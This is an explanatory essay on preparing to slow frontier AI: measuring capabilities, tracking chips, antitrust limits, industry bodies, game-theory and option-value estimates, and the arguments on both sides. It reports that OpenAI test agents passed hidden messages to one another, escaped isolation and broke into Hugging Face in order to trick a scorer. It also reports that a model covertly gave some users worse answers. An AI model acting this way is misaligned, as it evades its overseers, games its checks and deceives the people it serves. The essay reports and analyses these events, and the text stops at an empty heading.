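# Preparing to slow frontier AI: capability measurement, chip tracking, antitrust law, industry bodies and government power

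## What it means to prepare for slowing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since at least 2022, people have debated whether to deliberately slow these companies down. Some researchers, company staff and officials are now trying to build what a future slowdown would need. They aren't asking for one today, but they fear it will no longer be possible later if nobody prepares in time.

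Much of that work concerns hardware, because companies train and run these models on AI chips, specialised processors such as the GPUs that fill data centres. Training creates or improves a model by feeding it data or tasks and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs get better. Inference is running a finished model, as when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Both use compute, the computing power that researchers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Because training and inference are separate, a company could stop training stronger models and keep serving its current ones. Rodriguez makes this point in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* for people who think a slowdown would switch ChatGPT off.

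Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast frontier capabilities advance. It can take the form of a slower rate, a temporary pause, or a rule that a developer must meet some condition before each further step. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more narrowly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive within a given jurisdiction. Its proposals vary in strictness. In a pause, companies might have to devote all their compute to inference for customers, leaving none for training. In a milder scheme, they would devote 70% to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, and could use the remaining 5% to advance capabilities.

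A halt either has no planned end or ends only when a demanding condition is met. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has called for a halt through a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The call had over 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead argues for slowing progress rather than stopping it. Restraint covers all of these, from pacing to a full halt.

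Whichever form it took, a slowdown would draw on five kinds of groundwork:

- Measuring capabilities: without tests that both developers and outsiders trust, nobody can say when a limit applies or whether a company has stayed under it.
- Tracking chips: frontier training takes a great many AI chips, so records of where they are and what they do could expose a company or country that trains in secret.
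- Antitrust law: competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking laws against cartels, and would need to know what they may lawfully agree.
- Industry bodies: companies that want common limits need somewhere to set them, check them and deal with members who ignore them.
- Government capacity and influence: binding an unwilling company takes legal authority, officials who understand the technology, and enough independence from the companies to use both.

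### Why one company cannot easily slow alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or to race. The payoffs here are invented, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather both slow than both race, but each gets more by racing whatever the other does. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the laboratories.

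The pressures behind the 4 and the 0 are mostly commercial. Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in 2025, when it revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI held up its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first large stage of training, for a new model. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These examples suggest that a company can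 slow down alone for weeks, but they don't show that it could do so for a year.

A bare promise changes nothing in the table, since each company still gains a point by breaking it. Verification can change it. Let p be the probability that someone catches a company which races after agreeing to slow, and let F be the penalty it then pays, in the same units as the payoffs. Racing while the other company keeps its word is now worth 4 − pF on average, against 3 for keeping the agreement. Cheating stops paying once

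pF > 1.

A penalty of 2 deters cheating only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheats, while a penalty of 10 is enough if they catch more than one in ten. In this table the condition is the same if the other company is already cheating, because cheating then yields 1 − pF and complying yields 0.

Inspectors also sometimes accuse honest companies. If they do so with probability q, honesty is worth 3 − qF and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. If F = 4 and p = 0.5, the left side is 2 when there are no false accusations, so the agreement holds. If q is 0.3, the left side drops to 0.8 and companies do better by cheating. If a test accuses honest companies as often as cheats (p = q), no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

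Capability tests and chip records raise p and keep q down. A government, or an industry body that can impose real sanctions, supplies F. Antitrust law determines whether the companies may sign the agreement. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was addressing the antitrust risk by November 2026.

The table is crude, with two players, one round and payoffs that everybody accepts. Someone who believes that a reckless lead would end in disaster for the leader too might write 2 where the table has 4. Each company would then prefer to slow if it expected the other to slow, and verification would help even without a penalty because it would give each company a reason to expect that. Repeated rounds could also change the outcome. AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by all parties could let companies de-escalate gradually,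 but concedes that this would be fragile because any one company could defect and send the rest back to racing.

### The early debate

In his August 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety was similar, because the people trying to make AI safe were very close to the people trying to make it more powerful. This closeness explains some of the reluctance at the time to slow AI. Developers may listen to a safety movement that is close to them, but the movement will find it awkward to oppose what they do.

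In December of that year, Grace (2022) argued the other side in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that someone who fears a machine that could seize control of the world can try to build a harmless one first, or can try to prevent such machines altogether, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are. She thought the second option was basic and obvious enough to deserve consideration. It is unclear how much she and Alexander disagreed. Grace had responded to him in an interview, and in a later remark about *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* he wrote that he was not sure she was actually against him.

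That exchange was mostly about whether slowing was worth attempting. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. The signatories also wanted dedicated regulators and the tracking of large pools of computing power, which correspond to items in the list above.

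Three years later, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic took up part of the programme. According to Axios, it was the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. An accident at OpenAI followed.

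### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It reduced their safeguards and ran them as many separate agents, copies of a model that each work through a long task unsupervised. The test environments were meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly away from one another. The agents found ways to leave each other messages and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find a way to pass the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

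Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, then studied about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. The inquiry covered only the agents' behaviour during a single week. It did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its remedies would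 work. On those questions the public has mainly OpenAI's own account, which is unflattering in places. OpenAI reported that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant. Axios put those missed signs in the headline of its report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

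The incident changed what people close to the industry were willing to say in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and now counts "pacing capabilities when needed" among its safety measures. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, uses the same phrase.

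### The letter of 28 July 2026

One week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the means of pacing the whole frontier do not exist. Their one request is that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

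They name no tool, threshold or date. The text does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one, with a third party's support, if one became necessary.

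On the first day 1,134 people signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list made that evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August Willison gave a total of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

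Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent. He also cited a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The list is therefore good evidence about senior researchers but weak evidence about the whole workforce, most of whom may never have considered the question.

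The request was modest enough that people who disagree about much else could sign it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it, saying he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow down. Mowshowitz approved of the wording because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants AI development stopped, thought the same wording played down a danger to civilisation.

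The letter describes the danger of automated AI research, which Anthropic had raised seven weeks earlier. It never mentions Hugging Face, and the agents in the July break-in were cheating on a test rather than automating research. The timing of the break-in surely helped to gather signatures, but the incident probably does less to explain what the letter asks for.

By the end of November, some of the letter's backers were asking for more than tools. Amodei had urged the industry in a September essay to slow its capability work, and he now called on Congress to give the government power to temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. The Business Times reported that a few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay supporting "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

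## The case for building the tools before deciding to use them

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) examines in detail the fear behind this groundwork. Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but in this paper he calls for less than the stop that his colleague Soares wants. He asks what would have to stay true for governments to be able to restrain AI later if they chose to.

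### How governments could lose the ability

Barnett takes his starting picture of restraint from a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025. Under it, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check that nobody there uses them for banned training, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they go only there. They would also restrict research that weakens the compute limit, and let rival states verify all of this. Companies could keep running existing models.

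The limit applies to training because training is much easier to police than inference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it afterwards. Developers also have no way to prove that they have deleted a model. The top open models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies of them on many chips.

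Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to act before anyone trains what he calls a catastrophically dangerous model. A model qualifies if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, if it could substantially help to develop another model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. This includes an otherwise harmless model that is good enough at AI research to build a dangerous successor. If companies are as close to automating research as they believe, a limit based on this definition might have to take effect soon.

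He lists fifteen developments that would undermine such a regime, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip owners defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
| Compute thresholds | | Developers train one model across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithmic progress continues; new methods get dangerous capabilities from far less training compute, or from running models for longer |
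| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can keep itself running |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads beyond the US and China, or the two go to war | |

Many of these problems make others worse. A stock of untracked chips becomes more dangerous as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Once AI systems can do AI research, restrictions on human researchers achieve much less. If states don't trust the chip monitors, they may have to switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is out. That would end the income from inference and make it much harder to win domestic support for restraint.

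The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. He rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. He calls company influence reversible, even though he expects the companies to grow richer and perhaps to use their AI systems to sway the public.

For now, governments are in a fairly good position, because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to train a model across scattered sites.

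Barnett thinks nobody will see the point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. Governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it, so he advises them to act early.

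Not knowing where the line is doesn't by itself justify acting early, though. The line might be decades away, or the world might already have crossed it. Barnett's advice follows only if the downsides of acting early are small compared with the losses it could prevent.

He makes five recommendations:

- Track existing chips: governments should find stockpiles at home and abroad, and could require new chips to prove their location in order to work at all.
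- Keep chip production concentrated: export controls on manufacturing equipment would leave fewer factories to watch.
- Develop chip monitoring: it must distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by a hostile state.
- Track capabilities: developers should at least have to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, with legal protection for employees who blow the whistle.
- Start diplomacy: the United States and China could tell each other where their major data centres are.

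Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them, and some may not be small. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steering them towards cloud services, which would be a real loss to a university that wants its own machines.

A bigger difficulty is that none of the five steps would stop anyone from developing a dangerous model or slow algorithmic progress. Barnett considers both developments almost impossible to reverse. Tracking capabilities could at best give a government enough warning to do something else. A country could follow all of his advice and still lose the option to slow AI by waiting too long.

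### Anthropic's conditional statement

The tools would be more useful if companies were willing to slow down once they had them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had ways to verify what others were doing, provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

Anthropic attached conditions because it thinks a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who is in front. Such a pause could start immediately, but it "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic compares the task with arms control and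 thinks it is harder in one respect, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Past verification regimes took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts that the world has that long.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) reads the statement as a market leader publicly saying it is prepared to halt development of its most lucrative products if its competitors verifiably do the same. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* instead calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

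I'd be wrong to treat either reading as settled, because nobody can test the statement yet.

Anthropic's word "expect" is weaker than "promise", and its rivals control whether the condition is ever met. But until verification exists, Anthropic can keep its position without having to act on it, whether or not it is sincere. If the checks worked and rivals were willing, it would have to slow down or publicly back out. Even people who distrust the company therefore have a reason to want the tools.

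Anthropic's position has since shifted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That is hard to reconcile with the June statement, although a verified pause in several countries would address some of this worry. He still wants to slow down now, and the six-week delay he announced doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic also has a new rule, likewise independent of rivals, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable.

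These steps are small, and outsiders have few ways to check them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with employee-like access, who might eventually answer that objection.

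### Is preparation worth its price?

The general argument for preparing is about option value, which is the value of being able to make a choice later. Some invented numbers make it easier to test. Suppose that preparation costs 1. If restraint becomes necessary, it is worth 50 with the tools and 10 without them, because an improvised slowdown would be leakier and more expensive. Let r be the probability that restraint becomes necessary. Preparing is worth 50r − 1 on average and not preparing is worth 10r, so preparation pays if

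40r > 1,

or r > 2.5%. Somebody who thinks that AI will almost certainly never need restraining could still accept this bet. If r is 20%, preparing comes out ahead by 7.

If there is also a 10% chance that somebody misuses the tools, causing a loss of 60, the average value of preparing falls by 6, and the margin at r = 20% shrinks from 7 to 1. A government might, for instance, use its new powers against companies it dislikes. Preparing is then worthwhile only if r is above 17.5%. If the chance of misuse were 12%, preparing would lose value on average even at r = 20%.

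AI Futures Project thinks that the US government could already make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The value of restraint without tools might therefore be 40 rather than 10 for a domestic slowdown. At r = 20%, the tools would then add only 2, which covers their cost of 1 but not the 6 for misuse. For an international slowdown, however, the team thinks that unprepared countries might each have to shut down most of their GPUs for a time. The option-value argument is therefore stronger for tools that let countries check one another than for tools that a government would use at home.

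Governments can also wait, and build the tools only if the need becomes clear. Let w be the probability that the window closes while they wait, and keep r at 20%. Leaving misuse aside, preparing now is worth 9. Waiting is worth 49 if the need arises with the window still open (50 minus the cost of the tools) and 10 if it arises after the window has closed, which gives an average of

0.2 × (49 − 39w).

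Preparing now is better if w is above about 10%, or above about 85% if the misuse risk is included. The threshold rises so much because governments that wait never build a dangerous apparatus in the 80% of cases where they turn out not to need one. But this calculation assumes that they would recognise the need as soon as it arose, which Barnett thinks is unlikely.

Given these numbers, a lot depends on choosing tools that are hard to misuse. Fist, Khan and colleagues try to do this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They want any measure to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should be cheap, or useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. It should also avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries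 at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the June essay, said in his newsletter that the listed proposals would give countries "more moves they can make" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). Not all of the proposals are obviously low-regret. The think tank also wants to extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, and people who see the race itself as the danger may well regret that.

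### When to start slowing down

Supporters of preparation disagree about whether to slow anything down now. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan favour only preparing for now. They cite a simple METR forecast in which AI systems automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but they note that limited compute or diminishing returns could keep progress at its current rate. Slowing down could also delay new cures and other benefits. If measured capabilities later crossed a threshold for severe risk, they would push companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and into spreading existing AI. They worry that without preparation, a public backlash could produce cruder measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

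Another argument for holding back is that companies and governments may tolerate only so much slowing. If they slow down now, they may be unwilling to do so again when models are more dangerous. But agreements take a long time to negotiate, so people who wait for a warning sign may start too late.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project team was confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Team members' median estimates for its arrival ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought this would clearly be good on average, while others thought it neutral or weakly good. All of them wanted to pilot moderate pacing immediately so that governments and companies would learn how to do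 it.

Much of the disagreement is about when extra time is most useful. An early slowdown gives more time before Automated Coder and less during the rapid progress the team expects afterwards, when it thinks extra time would be more useful. It could also use up some of the American lead over China, although companies might use the delay to protect their models from theft. But a plan to wait for Automated Coder before slowing down could fail if the government changed its mind, or if more dangerous milestones had passed by the time everyone agreed that Automated Coder had arrived. Reaching that agreement could be slow because the definition depends on what companies would do in a situation they will probably never face.

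By December the project was taking a harder line. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the team thinks AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

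Lifland also estimates how much delay Anthropic's voluntary steps would cause. In the team's model, pausing pretraining for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation by about two months. These are medians of wide distributions from one team's model, but they suggest that the voluntary steps are more useful as practice than as a way to slow progress.

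Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, treats a slowdown as part of the preparation. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, but he was speaking for himself. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

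Slowing down now would make preparation much more burdensome. If it raised the burden in the earlier example from 1 to 5, and the 6 for misuse stayed the same, someone who puts r at 20% would expect to lose 3 by preparing this way, while someone who puts it at 50% would expect to gain 9. A slowdown would also hold back algorithmic progress and delay dangerous models, and Barnett's five recommendations would do little to slow either.

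## The case against preparing a slowdown

Some critics of preparing for an AI slowdown think that slowing down would be a mistake. Others would let companies slow down but object to what supporters of preparation want to build. Someone who expects a slowdown to be unwise might still put a little effort into keeping it possible. Preparation is a mistake only if slowing down will almost never be necessary, or if the tools would fail, do harm while nobody slows down, or lead people to slow down needlessly. A slowdown might never be necessary if AI turns out to be bad at improving itself, and the tools might fail if China kept racing or companies trained on stockpiled chips. Many critics would object even if the tools worked.

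### Rules that favour the leaders

David Sacks is an investor and President Trump's former AI "czar", and he now co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 September 2026, just after Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on frontier AI, so they can slow the frontier by slowing themselves. In his view, they don't need an antitrust exemption that would let them "form a cartel", an approval process that takes precedence over product liability, or evaluators with ties to Anthropic to police companies that aren't at the frontier. He suspects them of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

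Sacks therefore objects to preparing for a slowdown rather than to slowing down. But his advice leaves the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma, and a third company could overtake both. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told the French technology site Clubic that the laboratories want an antitrust exemption because they don't want to slow down alone.

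Rules can help large companies even if nobody intends them to. Suppose every developer of large models had to spend $50 million a year on tests. That would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its revenue, which was reportedly running at about $65 billion a year in August, but it would cost a start-up with revenue of $100 million half of its revenue. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this kind of argument against pacing. An agreed slowdown could also give the leading companies longer to sell their current models before anybody overtook them.

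Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more worried about who writes the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but doesn't want a few dominant companies to set both the safety standards and the speed of progress. He compares their plans with a 1975 decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it gave three firms official status without publishing how others could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. According to Gomez, there were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

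This precedent is a good reason to avoid closed lists of evaluators and to avoid letting companies pay for their own assessments. It is a weaker argument against outside assessment itself, since investors would probably not have been safer if banks had rated their own bonds. Gomez doesn't want to leave safety to the companies either. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that solutions will come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and that the world should coordinate on the risks. This approach would also require preparation, but with different people in charge.

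On the left, Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* similarly warns that the plan in the July employees' letter could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. It also asks whether the public has any right to refuse the technology, a question that pacing leaves open.

Anthropic gave these critics an example in June, when it released a model called Claude Fable 5. The 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would quietly give worse answers to people doing cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, then at a think tank, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic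 behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew.

Anthropic apologised within a day and made the limits visible, but did not say it would drop them. Howard's point therefore still holds, because a limit that binds only a company's rivals slows those rivals more than it slows frontier development. Ball, though, does not oppose preparation. He took a job at OpenAI the following week, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026). In July he signed the letter asking for tools to pace frontier development.

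Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that hold back frontier companies and help smaller ones. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn adds that big chains probably find San Francisco's food safety rules easier to follow, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants.

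Exemptions would spare the start-up its $50 million bill. If a limit applied only at the frontier, smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited. But a company that grew past the threshold would still have to follow rules that its larger rivals had helped write. The Indian Express reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, finds it suspicious that companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. The danger of capture is a strong argument against letting the leaders choose the evaluators or draft the limits, but a much weaker one against a public record of where large numbers of chips are, or against capability tests that several independent groups can run.

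### Whether the market already punishes unsafe AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary because companies already have good reasons to be careful. In a post on 15 September he argued that people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He expects trust to become one of the main things that distinguish models. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him saying that Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument the same day. He said companies should pause if they find a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez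 (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

If they are right, restraint will rarely be necessary and the tools will be of little use. Recent delays give them some support. Meta held back a product, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training without an agreement.

However, customers can punish only what they can see, and they mostly care about harm to themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, so no customer could have refused to buy it. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack would also prefer a model that does what he asks, so in that case the market rewards developers for making obedient models even though other people are harmed.

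Liability is meant to deal with harm to other people, but a company can't pay more than it has. Take a company worth $1 trillion, which is roughly how investors value the leading laboratories. Suppose that it runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

It would therefore have reason to spend up to $10 billion to remove the risk, a tenth of what the risk costs everyone. The gap widens as the possible disaster gets larger, so liability is least adequate for the disasters that supporters of pacing fear most.

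Competition also gives companies a financial reason not to delay a release. In an essay that Willison quoted in June, Ball explained that laboratories recoup much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before rivals catch up. Every week of delay uses up some of that time. A company might accept this to fix a known fault that would drive customers away, but it has less reason to delay over an uncertain danger that would mostly harm others.

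Zuckerberg supports some of the groundwork for a slowdown. He calls independent evaluators good practice and wants more of them, from a wider range of organisations. Buyers also need evaluators, because they can't reward a safer model unless somebody tells them which one it is. He also said that Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards AI that improves itself, and that other laboratories could do the same. That approach resembles the AI Futures Project's milder pacing scheme, and rivals would have more reason to follow Meta if they could verify what its chips were doing.

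### What delay would cost

The Fable 5 limits also angered Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist. He complained that the model would give less help with the AI side of research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He thinks restricting such capabilities to a small group slows science and is bad for humanity overall.

A rough calculation shows how large the losses from delay could be. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of these deaths, and that slowing it for a year would postpone this by a year. The delay would cost 600,000 lives. That is a terrible price if the delay achieves nothing. But if unrestrained AI might kill all 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost as long as it cut the probability of that by more than

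600,000 / 8 billion = 0.0075%.

If AI would instead prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to make up for those deaths. The 1% and the half are invented, and the calculation ignores economic growth and future generations. Even so, it suggests that the disagreement is mostly about how much a year of delay would improve safety. Someone who thinks the extra year would achieve nothing should oppose it even if they think AI is very dangerous.

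Delaying more capable models might not delay AI's benefits by as much. Amodei told a conference in September that companies are getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value of today's AI. If he is right, they could find many more uses for existing models during a slowdown. His estimate is only a guess, though, and wider use of existing models would do little for patients whose diseases those models can't help cure.

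All of these are costs of slowing. Preparation alone doesn't delay a cure, but it could make a needless slowdown more likely by making it easier. In the earlier option-value example, preparing came out ahead by 7 when the probability that restraint becomes necessary was 20%, leaving misuse aside. Suppose that in the other 80% of cases there is a 5% chance that a government slows AI down anyway because it has the tools, and that this costs 50. The expected loss is

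0.8 × 0.05 × 50 = 2,

and the margin drops from 7 to 5. If we also subtract the 6 for misuse, preparing loses 1 on average.

Preparing for a slowdown might reduce investment even if the slowdown never came. Ball pointed out that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that the government allows to use a model. He was discussing limits on access, which would hurt sales much more than a limit on training would. Still, investors might fund fewer data centres if they expected the government to use its new powers often.

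On the other hand, people who want to restrain AI won't necessarily wait for good tools. Some on the American left want moratoriums on new data centres. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Aaron Regunberg, who calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI. Holly Buck replies that it wouldn't halt AI, but would change companies' strategies and who gets access. A moratorium would also restrict the computing power available to run existing models, including any that help doctors and scientists. If the alternative to pacing is a measure like this, better tools could make delay less harmful.

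### Power over computing

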